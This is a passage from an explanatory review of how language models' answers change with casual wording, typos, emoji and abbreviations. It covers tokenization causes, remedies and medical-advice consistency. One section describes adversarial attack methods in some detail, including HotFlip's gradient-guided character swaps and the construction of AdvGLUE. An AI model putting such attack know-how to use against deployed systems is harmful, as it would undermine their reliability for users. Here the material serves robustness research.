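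Ayadi and colleagues also say that quantization can enhance robustness, mainly in how well a model's uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. They measure this as the probability that a correct answer comes with less uncertainty than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For the full LLaMA-3-8B, it fell from 0.72 on the original questions to 0.64 with sixteen changes. Some 4-bit versions scored higher than the full model. This could help a system that asks for clarification when it is unsure, but it would not make the model answer more of the altered questions correctly.

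### How recent are the models?

The newest models in these studies came out in August 2025, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. The table gives release dates.

| Study | Models and release dates |
|---|---|
| Otmakhova and colleagues | BERT (2018); GPT-2 and T5 (2019); GPT-4o (May 2024); Claude 3.5 (June 2024); Llama 3.1 (July 2024); DeepSeek R1 (January 2025); GPT-5 (August 2025) |
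| Kostić and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 (July to December 2024); Ministral and Mistral Large (October and November 2024); Gemma 3 (March to August 2025); GPT-4.1 mini and nano (April 2025); Mistral Small 3.2 (June 2025); Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite (mid-2025); updated Qwen3 (July and August 2025); GPT-5 mini and nano, and GPT-OSS (August 2025) |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (July 2024); Qwen2.5 (September 2024); Qwen3 (April 2025); DeepSeek-Reasoner (2025) |
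| Ayadi and colleagues | OPT (2022); LLaMA-3 (April 2024); LLaMA-3.2 (September 2024); Qwen3 (April 2025) |
| *Prompt PerturbAItions* | LLaMA-3 (April 2024); Gemma 2 (2024); Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.2 (September 2024); Gemini 2.5 Flash (mid-2025); GPT-5-nano (August 2025) |
| Singh and colleagues, revised version | GPT-4 (March 2023) and LLaMa-3 (April 2024), among others |

Newer models will probably make fewer errors on tests like these simply because they are more accurate, and a model that answers nearly every question correctly in both styles must have a low U. But so far, newer models have not always been more consistent. GPT-5 came out more than a year after Claude 3.5, and the two have the same score on casual pronoun questions and differ by one problem in casual mathematics.

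## Why does a change of style change the answer, and what reduces the effect?

A change of style can break words into tokens that were rare in the model's training data, or replace a word with a symbol that the model cannot process. It can also introduce an ambiguous abbreviation, combine ordinary words into a rare phrase, or remove the part of the sentence that asks for an answer. Rare tokens probably explain much of the harm from repeated letters, but little of the harm from abbreviations and casual wording. Most remedies that researchers have tested deal with misspelling, and some of them slow the model down or lower its accuracy on ordinary questions.

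### Unfamiliar tokens

For a common word that stays whole, the model looks up a single vector that training has adjusted many times. If a change splits the word, the model has to build the meaning from pieces that rarely appeared together in training. A piece can also mislead the model if it is itself a word. For example, most of the tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compare split the historical spelling "capitall" into "capit" and "all", although "all" is unrelated to capital cities.

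One experiment shows fairly directly that the way a tokenizer splits text can itself lower accuracy. Zhuo and colleagues put the letter "A" after every character of school mathematics problems, and Qwen3-30B then solved only 3.2 percent of them. It did much better when they inserted two A's each time, even though that added twice as much noise. They found that the tokenizer often merged a single A with a neighbouring character. When they made every character a separate token, this advantage disappeared. Only the tokenization had changed, not the text, so the tokenization must have caused the difference.

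Results on ordinary typos support this explanation less strongly. The table shows how eight tokenizers split "doctor" and the typo "doctro", and the relative drop in each research model's accuracy on the whole set of English typos.

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" | Drop for English typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro | 0.08 |
| Aya | doctor | doct + ro | 0.10 |
| Tekken | doctor | doct + ro | 0.11 |
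| mBERT | doctor | doc + tro | 0.11 |
| ByT5 | single letters | single letters | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | doctor | doct + ro | 0.18 |
| Comma | do + ctor | doc + tro | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro | 0.24 |

Altıntaş and colleagues say that tokenizers with whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable to noise, because one wrong letter breaks up a familiar word, while smaller pieces change less. The English typo scores don't follow this pattern. Aya, Tekken, GPT-2 and GPT-4o all split the misspelled "doctor" the same way, but their scores drop by anywhere from 0.10 to 0.24. Comma and ByT5 split even the correct spelling into smaller pieces, yet both drop by more than the average of 0.15. These splits are for only one word, and a few questions could account for most of the gaps between scores, so the way a tokenizer splits words may still have a moderate effect.

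ByT5 also helps show which style changes do harm by producing unfamiliar tokens. It reads one byte at a time, so altered English spelling never gives it an unfamiliar token. If such tokens caused most of the harm, ByT5's drops should be much smaller than those of the other models. Only its drop for letter repetition is, at about half the average. Its drop is larger than average for emoji, and within 0.02 of the average for abbreviations, casual wording, search queries and word reordering. ByT5 also learned from the least text, which may have held it back, but this handicap would have to cancel the benefit of reading bytes almost exactly in all four of those last tests, so there was probably little benefit.

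Altıntaş and colleagues don't show how the models split stretched words, but the historical spelling "capitall" is similar. XGLM splits it into "capital" and "l", keeping the original word whole, and has the smallest drop for letter repetition. mBERT splits it the same way and has a slightly smaller drop than average. Across the fourteen models, the drops for historical spellings and repeated letters correlate at about 0.47. This is consistent with a shared cause, but with so few models it could be chance.

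### Emoji that the tokenizer cannot read

A flag emoji consists of two special characters that stand for the letters of a country code, such as J and P for Japan. Altıntaş and colleagues describe how eleven of their tokenizers handle the Japanese flag, and conclude that having emoji in the vocabulary leads to good performance on emoji substitution. The table groups the models' drops accordingly.

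| What the flag becomes | Drop for emoji substitution | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One token for the whole flag | Aya 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Two tokens, for J and P | Qwen-3 0.14, GPT-4o 0.16, Gemma-2 0.18, GPT-2 0.26, Tekken 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Bytes | BLOOM 0.20, Llama-3.2 0.25, TokenMonster 0.25 | 0.23 |
| An "unknown" token | mBERT 0.29, XGLM 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Not described | Comma 0.23, ByT5 0.32, Phi-3 0.33 | 0.29 |

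The order of the averages makes sense. The letters J and P are a good clue to the country. Bytes keep all the information, but the model has to learn what a long and otherwise meaningless sequence stands for. The "unknown" token loses all the information because the tokenizer uses the same token for every symbol it lacks.

The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. The six tokenizers with emoji in their vocabulary average about 0.19, but GPT-2 and Tekken do worse than all three that fall back to bytes. If vocabulary made no difference, a rank test would find a gap this large between those six models and the other five about one time in eight. The grouping is also uncertain. A table elsewhere in the paper lists XGLM as falling back to bytes and TokenMonster as ignoring unknown characters, which contradicts the account of the flag. A tokenizer that has a token for one flag may also lack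 tokens for other emoji in the test.

Of the three models in the last row, ByT5 always reads bytes, and Comma and Phi-3 fall back to bytes for characters missing from their vocabularies. If all three are counted in the byte group, its average rises to 0.26, and the gap between models with and without emoji tokens is less likely to be due to chance, at about 4 percent. But reading bytes is then only a little better than having no information at all. The models probably learned little about emoji from their training text, which came from educational web pages. A token in the vocabulary helps only if it appears often enough in the training text for the model to learn its meaning.

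### Short forms with more than one meaning

A model can have trouble with an abbreviation that has several meanings, such as "min", or with one whose meaning it never learned. Altıntaş and colleagues include both standard and domain-specific abbreviations, and the domain-specific ones could require specialist knowledge.

Both reasons fit the scores better than token splitting does. Scores drop substantially for every tokenizer, and the drops fall in a fairly narrow range, as expected if the difficulty lies in the questions or in the training text the models share. The much smaller drop for Italian abbreviations also fits, if those are easier to recognise.

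Researchers could separate the two reasons by asking people to answer the abbreviated questions from the same four options. If people fail on the same items as the models, the short forms are ambiguous. If people have no trouble, the models lack knowledge, and more training on abbreviated text should help.

### Ordinary words in an unusual sentence

Casual wording can change a model's answer even when no word is misspelled or altered. Three of the fourteen models fail on "Turkey's capital turns out to be", which contains only common English words. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that the way tokenizers handle casual phrases may interfere with a model's access to facts. They add that the problem also involves how models combine style with meaning.

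A simpler explanation is that people rarely write "turns out to be" before the name of a city. The phrase usually introduces a surprise, and a description often follows it, as in "turns out to be smaller than its largest city". The model then assigns a lower probability to all four cities, and a small lead for Ankara over the more famous Istanbul can disappear. This would also explain why eleven models still answer correctly, since Ankara's lead may have been larger in those models.

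Misspelling "week" as "weak" shows even more clearly that a model can fail when the tokenizer keeps every word whole. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that both words have their own tokens, yet six models get the question wrong. The model receives a familiar word with the wrong meaning.

A missing verb can do more harm than a rare phrase. Contractions support the earlier explanation that search queries do harm because their keywords no longer form a sentence that the answer completes. The contraction "Google's" removes the verb "is" but leaves the name intact. Eight of the ten tokenizers with published splits cut it into "Google" and "'s". XGLM and mBERT cut it into three pieces, yet both have a drop of 0.26 for contractions, slightly below the average of 0.28. The number of pieces therefore seems to matter less than the loss of the verb.

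### Why word order matters so little

Word reordering keeps each word intact, and a short factual question usually still has enough clues to answer it. A model that uses only "capital" and "Japan" can still choose Tokyo from four cities. A reordered prompt such as "Of Japan the capital is" also still calls for an answer.

Older results also support this. When Moradi and Samwald shuffled words in 2021, BERT kept more than four-fifths of its score for sorting questions by type, a task in which a few keywords are often enough to find the answer. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) compares shuffled tokens with shuffled letters, each within groups of two, three or five. Models generally did better with shuffled tokens, and they did worst when random letters were added, deleted or replaced. Its models are now old, but the comparison suggests that losing a word harms performance more than moving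 it.

A small drop after reordering doesn't prove that a model understands word order, because the model may have ignored the order, which is harmless only if the meaning stays the same. Otmakhova and colleagues also tested changes that alter the meaning, such as turning "Bob sued Bill" into "Bill sued Bob". In their pronoun questions, these swaps changed the correct answer 82 percent of the time. The average U was 21.9 percent for these swaps and 11.1 percent for all kinds of change. For GPT-5, the figures were 16.7 and 7.7 percent. Models therefore make more mistakes when the answer depends on who did what, and a test about capital cities wouldn't reveal this weakness.

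### How larger models recover damaged words

Larger models can often read words that their tokenizers have split into fragments. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* attributes their success with scrambled words to a strong tolerance for fragmented tokens and to two ways of correcting for the scrambling. The model can do this explicitly, by writing out a clean version of the text before solving the problem, or implicitly, by recovering the meaning in its internal calculations.

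In the earlier paper by Zhuo and colleagues, when the larger models solved clean problems with every character as a separate token, they did not mention the strange tokens in their answers or try to put them back together. Most of this tolerance therefore seems to be implicit.

When every visible character was followed by an invisible one, Qwen3-30B wrote out a clean version of the text in 67 percent of its answers and Llama 3.1-70B in only 5 percent. The researchers expected the models to copy the visible characters one by one and skip the rest, but the models wrote the clean text in whole words or large parts of words. Qwen3-30B did this even after the researchers showed it an example of clean text with every character as a separate token. They conclude that the model has already understood a word by the time it writes it.

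That conclusion is plausible but not certain, because a model could copy letters internally and still write the result as a whole word. Zhuo and colleagues also found that some of the model's attention heads, the parts that select which earlier tokens to use, focused mainly on the real characters. In most layers, the internal values for the clean and damaged texts had a similarity above 0.6. The researchers present these checks as initial attempts to test the idea.

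The same process should help with "sooo", which still contains all the letters of "so" in the right order. It should help less with "cap.", where some letters are missing, and not with a flag, which contains none of the word's letters. The research models may be too small to recover words well, which could be why repeated letters still hurt their performance.

### Reading bytes instead of words

A byte-level tokenizer avoids unfamiliar tokens because it splits text into single bytes instead of words or parts of words. ByT5, which uses one, had a drop of only 0.06 for English spelling mistakes, compared with an average of 0.14. But among the style changes, it helped mainly with letter repetition, where it answered only about two more questions correctly than the average model, out of roughly 41.

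ByT5 uses an average of 4.40 tokens per English word, while the other thirteen tokenizers use between 1.14 and 1.75. It needs about two and a half to four times as many tokens for the same text, so much less text fits within a fixed token limit. In Farsi, ByT5 needs 7.72 tokens per word.

Some newer designs try to keep the benefit with less computation by grouping bytes into longer units inside the model. Altıntaş and colleagues tested two of them, BLT and Bolmo, and found no clear advantage. BLT-1B has the same average drop as the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B, 0.21. Bolmo-1B has a drop of 0.23 for English noise, larger than that of any of the fourteen research models. The researchers suggest that these designs may share some of a tokenizer's weaknesses because they learn their groups from training text. There are no published register and style scores for these or the other industry-trained models.

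Changing only how the software scores the options can also reduce the effect in an existing model. Exact byte-level scoring, a method by Phan and colleagues, calculates the probability of each byte from the model's token probabilities, without new training. When Altıntaş and colleagues applied it to their Gemma-2 model, the average drop fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

This looks like a large improvement, but canonical accuracy also fell, from 0.86 to 0.65. Multiplying each accuracy by the share that survives the changes gives a rough accuracy on the altered questions:

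0.86 × (1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.64 with normal scoring

0.65 × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 0.54 with exact byte-level scoring

A user would probably get fewer correct answers on both kinds of question. With English noise, for example, the drop was 0.16 with either method, but canonical accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.78, so accuracy on the noisy questions fell from about 82 to 66 percent.

Such a large loss on clean questions is surprising, because the byte-level version is supposed to be statistically equivalent to the original model. The software may explain part of the loss. Its public release depends heavily on one type of tokenizer and needs manual changes to handle Chinese and Farsi. It also takes several hours to run 40 examples that normally take a few minutes.

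### Cleaning up the text

Unicode normalization replaces special characters with standard ones before tokenization. XGLM uses the NFKC form, which turns circled, raised or double-struck letters into ordinary letters. Its average drop on this kind of text is 0.09, compared with 0.58 to 0.67 for the other thirteen models. Of the remedies covered here, normalization has the clearest effect, and it takes very little computation.

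NFKC normalization is irreversible, however. It turns "m²" into "m2", so the model can't distinguish a raised 2 from an ordinary one. A tokenizer that always normalizes text also can't reproduce such characters faithfully. Normalization does nothing for styles its rules don't cover, and XGLM has the largest drop of any model, 0.87, when the text is upside down.

NFKC doesn't help with the five style perturbations either. The letters in "sooo" are already standard, and emoji substitution hurts XGLM as much as it hurts other models. A separate program could replace the flag with the word "Japan" or shorten runs of repeated letters, but it would need exceptions. A rule that removed every double letter would turn "good" into "god", and one that allowed double letters would leave "soo" unchanged. The program would also have to choose one meaning for an ambiguous emoji, like the wave in the question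 about tides, before the model had seen the rest of the question.

A tokenizer can also reduce variation by using the same tokens for different forms of a word. Gemma-2 has separate tokens for "hello" and "Hello", so the model has to learn that they mean nearly the same. TokenMonster limits such duplicates, and Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this explains its robustness. Capitalizing the text did not lower its accuracy (a drop of −0.03, compared with an average of 0.14). But, as the earlier scores showed, its canonical accuracy is low and its robustness does not extend to the English style changes.

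### Training on more varied text

If rare phrasing and unfamiliar short forms cause much of the harm, training on text that contains them should help. Results from the industry-trained models that Altıntaş and colleagues tested give some indirect support for this. Their average drop is 0.09 for mathematical notation and 0.12 for scientific diagrams and notation, compared with 0.22 and 0.28 for the research models. For Unicode styling, which is probably rare even in large collections of text, their average drop is 0.46, not much lower than the research models' 0.53. Altıntaş and colleagues think more diverse training text is the likely reason for the smaller drops, but the two groups of models also differ in size and length of training.

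Training a model to follow instructions does not reliably reduce the effect. The average drop shrinks from 0.21 to 0.16 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.17 to 0.15 for Gemma-2-2B, but it grows from 0.17 to 0.19 for Llama-3.2-3B and stays at 0.19 for Llama-3.1-8B.

It would take less work to vary the tokens and leave the text unchanged. BPE-dropout does this during training by randomly skipping some of the steps that join letters into longer tokens, so the model is trained on several splits of the same word. Altıntaş and colleagues recommend studying this method but did not test it. It might help a model handle spellings such as "doctro" and "capitallll", but it would not teach the model what "cap." means or how to complete a casual sentence.

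The best evidence would come from training one model with plenty of casual writing and an otherwise identical one without it. This would be expensive but feasible at a small scale, since each of the fourteen research models took three to five days to train on a machine with eight H100 processors. The casual text would take up part of a fixed training budget, so researchers would also need to check accuracy on standard questions. Training on paraphrases is a narrower option, and the earlier result from reWordBench suggests it can work for reward models.

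### Rewriting the question first

A model can also rewrite a damaged question in standard form before answering it. Zhuo and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-30B on mathematics problems full of invisible characters. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent with "thinking" mode off. It solved 94.1 percent of the clean problems.

| Prompt | One invisible character each time | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
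| No instruction | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Instruction to remove the noise | 66.0 | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| One example of rewriting | 78.8 | 20.8 | 8.5 |

The example recovered about 70 percent of the lost accuracy with one invisible character each time, but very little with three. The instruction also helped in thinking mode, raising accuracy with one invisible character from 57.5 to 72.8 percent.

The rewrite has to be correct to be useful. When Qwen3-30B wrote an accurate clean version without being instructed to, it solved 93 percent of the problems. When its version had errors or left out important information, it solved 28 percent, slightly fewer than the 33 percent it solved with no rewrite. The problems it rewrote correctly may have been easier, so the 93 percent probably overstates the benefit. The gains in the table are better evidence, because each row uses the same problems.

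It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to informal questions. A simple program could accurately restore text with invisible characters by deleting them, but a casual question has no single original to recover. To put "grabs a few more" into formal English, the model has to leave the number unspecified. To expand "CA", it has to guess which place the writer meant. It may also replace technical terms, as happened in the question about Maslow. Each rewrite also adds to the length and cost of the response.

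A fair test would apply the rewriting step to standard questions as well as casual ones. If rewriting helps with casual questions but harms standard ones, a system would need a way to decide when to use it. Human readers should also check whether the rewritten questions have kept their meaning.

Warning the model about the change is easier, but it did not reliably help GPT-5 with casual wording, and the results for other kinds of change were no better. Otmakhova and colleagues' warning lowered U by an average of only 0.2 points across all tasks and kinds of change. U fell by 1.9 points on finding names but rose by 1.5 on following instructions. The researchers found that GPT-5 sometimes treated the warning as one of the instructions it had to follow. For example, it could take a note that the text had been "modified to contain negation" as a requirement for its own reply.

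The warning described what had happened to the text, while the prompts in the mathematics experiment led Qwen3-30B to repair it. This may explain why only the prompts clearly helped, but Qwen3-30B had also lost half of its accuracy, so it had much more to regain. Some of the small changes in GPT-5's results may come from random sampling.

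## How do style tests differ from adversarial attacks?

A style test measures how often a model fails when a question takes a form that people commonly use. An adversarial attack searches for a change that makes a particular model fail. Both can use the same edit, such as an extra letter.

| | Style test | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the change | A native speaker, a fixed rule or a separate language model | A search program, or a person trying to make the model fail |
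| Does the tested model guide the choice? | No, every model gets the same altered questions | Yes, through its outputs or its gradients |
| Must the result look like something people write? | Yes | Not necessarily, though many attacks limit the change or try to keep the meaning |
| What a failure shows | The model mishandles a wording that users may well type | At least one allowed change defeats this model |

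A gradient measures how a small change to each part of the input would affect the model's error. Only someone with access to the model's internal values can compute it.

*Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models* (2023) divides the process of altering a text into four parts: the kind of edit, the limits on it, a goal to maximize and a search method. A style test needs only the first two. For example, Tran's rule for realistic typos imitates keyboard slips, missed spaces and phonetic misspellings, and picks them with a seed, without querying the model. An attack also searches for the edit that most harms the model's performance.

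### Average error and worst-case error

The difference can be written as two formulas:

average error = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Eₜ [ error(f(t(x)), y) ], with t drawn from the wordings people use

worst-case error = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over t in S of error(f(t(x)), y) ]

Here x is a question, y its correct answer, t a way of rewording it, and f the model. The error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, E is an average, and S is the set of changes an attacker may use. If a model fails on one of five equally common wordings of a question, its average error on that question is 0.2 and its worst-case error is 1.

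These definitions follow work on image recognition. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) contrasts average performance on common kinds of image damage with worst-case performance on small changes tailored to one classifier. It also defines a measure similar to the flip rate.

If S includes every wording used to compute the average error, the worst-case error is at least as high as the average. However, an attack usually tries only some of the allowed changes, so the measured worst-case error can be too low. A stronger search might find more failures.

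### Reporting the worst of several wordings

Suppose a researcher asks each question in five altered wordings, and each wording independently has a 10 percent chance of flipping the model's answer. The chance that at least one of the five flips it is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent. The expected flip rate is therefore 10 percent if the researcher counts each altered wording separately, but 41 percent if the researcher counts the questions with at least one flip.

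Real rewordings do not flip answers independently, because some questions are fragile. If Tokyo has only a small lead over Kyoto, almost any rewording could reverse it, while a large lead could survive all five. Different styles can also cause the same problem, such as splitting the same word into unfamiliar tokens. The next table shows how much this dependence matters when the average flip rate is 10 percent in every case.

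| Pattern of flips | At least one of five wordings flips the answer | At least two do |
|---|---|---|
| Each wording acts independently | 41% | 8% |
| One question in five is fragile, and each wording independently flips it half the time | 19% | 16% |
| The same tenth of questions flip in all five wordings | 10% | 10% |

Researchers therefore need the results for each question, because they can't calculate the other figures from the average alone. Similar styles can also distort an average. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) says that two kinds of image damage overlap when networks' robustness to one correlates with their robustness to the other. A benchmark with several overlapping kinds can give too much weight to one weakness.

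A worst-of-several score also rises with the number of wordings. With twenty independent wordings instead of five, at least one would flip the answer for 88 percent of questions. The baseline from repeated runs rises in the same way, so it needs as many repeats as there are altered wordings. If each repeat independently flips the answer 6 percent of the time, five repeats would produce at least one flip for 27 percent of questions.

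Researchers can measure error on "the worst of several styles" in two ways. They can report the style with the highest average error across questions, or they can pick the most harmful style separately for each question. The second measure is closer to an attack because researchers choose each wording based on the model's failures. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) considers it more natural for security. An opponent could go further and combine changes, as *Position* (2024) points out for images. In a style test, that might mean a casual question with an emoji and stretched letters.

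### HotFlip

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used gradients to attack a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four topics. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label from "World", with 57 percent confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95 percent.

The program first estimates how much each possible character swap would raise the classifier's error. To do this, it subtracts the gradient for the old character from the gradient for the new one, which is much faster than trying every swap. It then uses a beam search, which keeps several promising sets of changes and extends each of them. In the main experiment, it kept ten sets and could change at most 10 percent of the characters. It rejected any edit that produced another known word, to reduce the risk of changing the meaning. This rule would exclude changing "desert"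 to "dessert".

The attack needed to change only about 4 percent of the characters on average, and it did much more damage than random character changes. People's median accuracy at sorting the stories fell only from 87.5 to 85.7 percent.

Training the classifier on random character changes reduced the attack's success rate only from 98.2 to 95.6 percent, while training on HotFlip's own changes reduced it to 69.3 percent. A model trained on plenty of random noise can therefore still be easy to attack. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) describes similar findings for image networks.

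Training against attacks can lower performance on ordinary inputs. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), which looks for a balance between average and worst-case performance, describes this effect as well known. With HotFlip, however, the classifier's error on clean stories fell from 8.3 to 7.7 percent.

HotFlip was much less successful when it had to replace whole words and keep the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only similar words of the same part of speech, and excluded very common words such as "the". With one or two replacements per film review, they produced only 41 successful examples, or 2 percent of the reviews the classifier had judged correctly. In one negative review, replacing "good" with "terrific" was enough to change the classifier's prediction. The classifier is old, but the result shows how much an attack's success can depend on the limits placed on it.

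### AdvGLUE, a fixed set of adversarial examples

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, used fourteen attack methods to build a benchmark called AdvGLUE from existing language-understanding tasks. Some methods were programs and others were sets of handmade examples. For most of the automatic attacks, the researchers worked as follows:

1. A program altered each text to make a stand-in model fail. The stand-ins were BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models. One method, TextFooler, found the words that mattered most to the model's answer and replaced them with near-synonyms.
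2. The researchers kept examples that also fooled the other two stand-ins. They removed texts with more than 15 percent of their words changed, or, for changes to whole sentences, kept the versions closest in meaning to the originals.
3. Five people labelled each remaining example. The researchers kept it if at least four agreed and their label matched the original.

About 90 percent of the examples failed these checks. The paper's summary says that all of these changed the meaning or misled people, but according to its detailed account, automatic filters removed 60 to 80 percent of the examples, mainly for not fooling all three stand-in models or for changing too many words. People then rejected roughly 50 to 70 percent of the rest. Even that second rate may exaggerate how often the attacks spoil a text, because an example whose correct answer has changed is especially likely to "fool" every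 model and so pass the filters.

The surviving examples were very hard for models of the time. ELECTRA's average score fell from 93.2 on the original tasks to 41.7 on AdvGLUE, and the best model, DeBERTa, scored 60.9. BERT did worse than random guessing, but the researchers had kept many of the examples because another copy of BERT got them wrong.

A published set of adversarial examples doesn't adapt to the model under test. A newer model might score well because it lacks BERT's weaknesses, yet still fail against an attack designed for it. Wang and colleagues therefore describe AdvGLUE's conditions as only approximately worst-case.

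AdvGLUE also shows that natural-looking text can be adversarial. One part comes from ANLI, a dataset for which people wrote sentences to fool a model. DeBERTa scored 22.8 percent on this part and 74.9 percent on the typo attacks. Because the ANLI writers were trying to make a model fail, DeBERTa's score on their sentences does not estimate how often ordinary writing would cause errors.

### Chosen replacements compared with random ones

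In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare optimized and random changes more closely. They altered 300 Wikipedia passages and tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. At randomly chosen positions, their version of HotFlip used gradients to list 50 replacement tokens, tried them all, and kept the one that raised the model's loss most. For the control, they put random tokens in the same positions.

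The table gives loss and output divergence for the smallest GPT-2. Loss is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the text, and output divergence is the share of the generated text that would need editing to match the output for the clean passage. The model's loss on clean passages was 3.92.

| Change | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% | Output divergence at 5% | Output divergence at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
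| Synonyms | 4.21 | 5.43 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.52 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| HotFlip tokens | 5.38 | 11.03 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 7.19 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Random characters | 6.10 | 7.21 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

HotFlip raised the loss about 1.6 times as much as random tokens did at both rates. It also did more damage on both measures for all six models. Both methods changed the same positions, so the difference comes from the choice of replacements. The attack could have been stronger, because the original HotFlip also chose which positions to change.

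Most of the extra damage seems to come from trying many replacements. At the 30 percent rate, random tokens raised the loss to 8.52. HotFlip raised it to 8.91 when it tried only the token that the gradient ranked highest, and to 11.65 when it tried 100 candidates. A worst-case result can therefore depend on how much the attack searches. The one-candidate comparison is rough, because the attack left a token unchanged if no candidate raised the loss.

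Typos and random characters changed the output more than HotFlip did, but their rates are percentages of characters, while HotFlip's are percentages of tokens. If 5 percent of characters change at random, about 23 percent of five-letter words contain at least one change. Comparing HotFlip with random tokens is a fairer test of an optimized attack's advantage, because both make the same number of edits in the same places.

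The study measures loss rather than whether answers are correct. A different continuation can be equally good, and an improbable replacement could raise the loss just because the model did not expect that token. The replacements also did not have to look natural. The results support the claim that optimized tokens disrupt these small models more than random ones, but they do not show how much an attack would lower accuracy on readable questions.

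### Do natural changes do more harm than attacks?

Otmakhova and colleagues conclude from the FLUKE tests that models are less robust to natural, linguistically valid changes than to adversarial corruption. However, their "adversarial" group consists of small changes to spelling, capitals and punctuation, such as "beautifull" for "beautiful", which GPT-4o made without searching for changes that would make a tested model fail. The comparison therefore doesn't include an optimized attack, and the group doesn't fit the paper's own description of adversarial examples as products of a search that uses a model's loss or gradient.

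Even as a comparison with untargeted corruption, the claim holds for casual style but not for every natural change. Replacing words with synonyms, idioms and similar alternatives has an average unrobustness score of 6.0, the same as changing capitals, and using old-fashioned words scores only 4.8. These averages cover all six tasks and the models tested on each.

In a fair test, people would approve perhaps 50 casual versions of each question, all with the same answer. Researchers could then compare a random version with the one that hurts the model's performance most. They could do the same with 50 misspelled versions, changing a similar amount of text. This would separate the effect of casual wording from the effect of searching for a failure. FLUKE does not test whether a random casual version does more harm than the worst misspelled one, and the question remains open.

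### Ordinary use and resistance to an opponent

A style test can help estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, but only if its questions reflect how people write. *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* (2021) calls data of this kind "paramount" for average-case tests. Most style benchmarks give each perturbation a similar weight, however often it occurs in real messages.

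The overall error rate can depend heavily on how much weight each style of wording gets. On the English questions by Altıntaş and colleagues, the research models' average error rates were about 5 percent for canonical wording, 20 percent for colloquial wording and 30 percent for abbreviations. Averaging all five named perturbations equally gives about 23 percent. If 75 percent of real questions used canonical wording, 20 percent were colloquial and 5 percent contained abbreviations, the rate would be about 9 percent. Neither figure is an estimate for an actual service, because nobody has measured how often its users write in each style.

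A good average score does not show that a model can resist an attacker. Suppose a model passes a test of 300 randomly chosen wordings. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, since a model with that rate would pass all 300 about 5 percent of the time. Ordinary users might rarely use a wording that causes a failure, but an attacker who found one could use it repeatedly.

A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but not how often ordinary users would encounter it. A failed attack is evidence that the model resists that method under the limits and amount of searching used. This evidence is stronger if the attack was designed for the model and any defences it has, because an attack designed for an older model may miss new weaknesses.

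*Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* recommends that developers report both average-case and worst-case performance on each tested dimension in a model card, the document that describes a model's uses and limits. For casual wording, a developer could give the error rate on a sample of real questions, then the error rate when each question is replaced by the one the model handles worst out of a stated number of approved rewrites.

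## When should the answer stay the same, and who is affected when it does not?

When only the style of a question changes, the facts, calculations and substance of any advice should stay the same, though the answer's tone, length and vocabulary may change. In medical tests, models sometimes changed their advice when a patient's message became more emotional or badly typed, and some of those changes left patients with less care than they needed. The harm probably falls unevenly across users, but most of the evidence comes from artificially rewritten messages, not messages written by the people likely to be affected.

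### What should stay fixed and what may change

The table applies this distinction to two invented questions.

| | Factual question | Medical question |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | At what temperature does water boil at sea level? | I have had chest pain for an hour, and it has spread to my left arm. What should I do? |
| Casual wording | what temp does water boil at sea level lol | chest pain for an hr n now its in my left arm lol what do i do |
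| What should stay fixed | 100 °C (212 °F) | Call an ambulance now, because this could be a heart attack |
| What may change | Whether the answer explains the effect of air pressure | How formal or reassuring the reply is, provided the instruction comes first |

In the medical example, "lol" could mean the writer is calm, embarrassed or frightened. The symptoms require an ambulance in every case, so the model can give the right advice without working out the writer's mood. Recommending rest only to the casual writer would be a dangerous error.

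People adapt to each other in conversation, so a change in reply length is not in itself a fault. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) scores how closely replies match the length of a user's message. People score 0.69, a random baseline scores 0.66, and Llama 3 models score between 0.65 and 0.72, so neither people nor these models match length very closely.

There are two positions on whether a user's style should affect the substance of a model's answer. The first is that it should not, because the truth does not depend on who is asking. Users also can't see what a model has inferred about them, so they can't correct it, and a wrong inference is likely to recur every time they write.

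According to the second view, style is evidence that a good adviser uses. Sudden difficulty with writing can be a symptom of a stroke, so a garbled message from someone who normally types well may be a warning sign. A question full of medical shorthand probably comes from someone who doesn't need the terms explained.

The disagreement largely comes down to how reliable the evidence is and what a wrong guess would cost. Suppose that minors send 20 percent of the messages to a service, and that they stretch words in 30 percent of their messages, compared with 10 percent for adults. The probability that a message with stretched words comes from a minor is

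(0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 0.43

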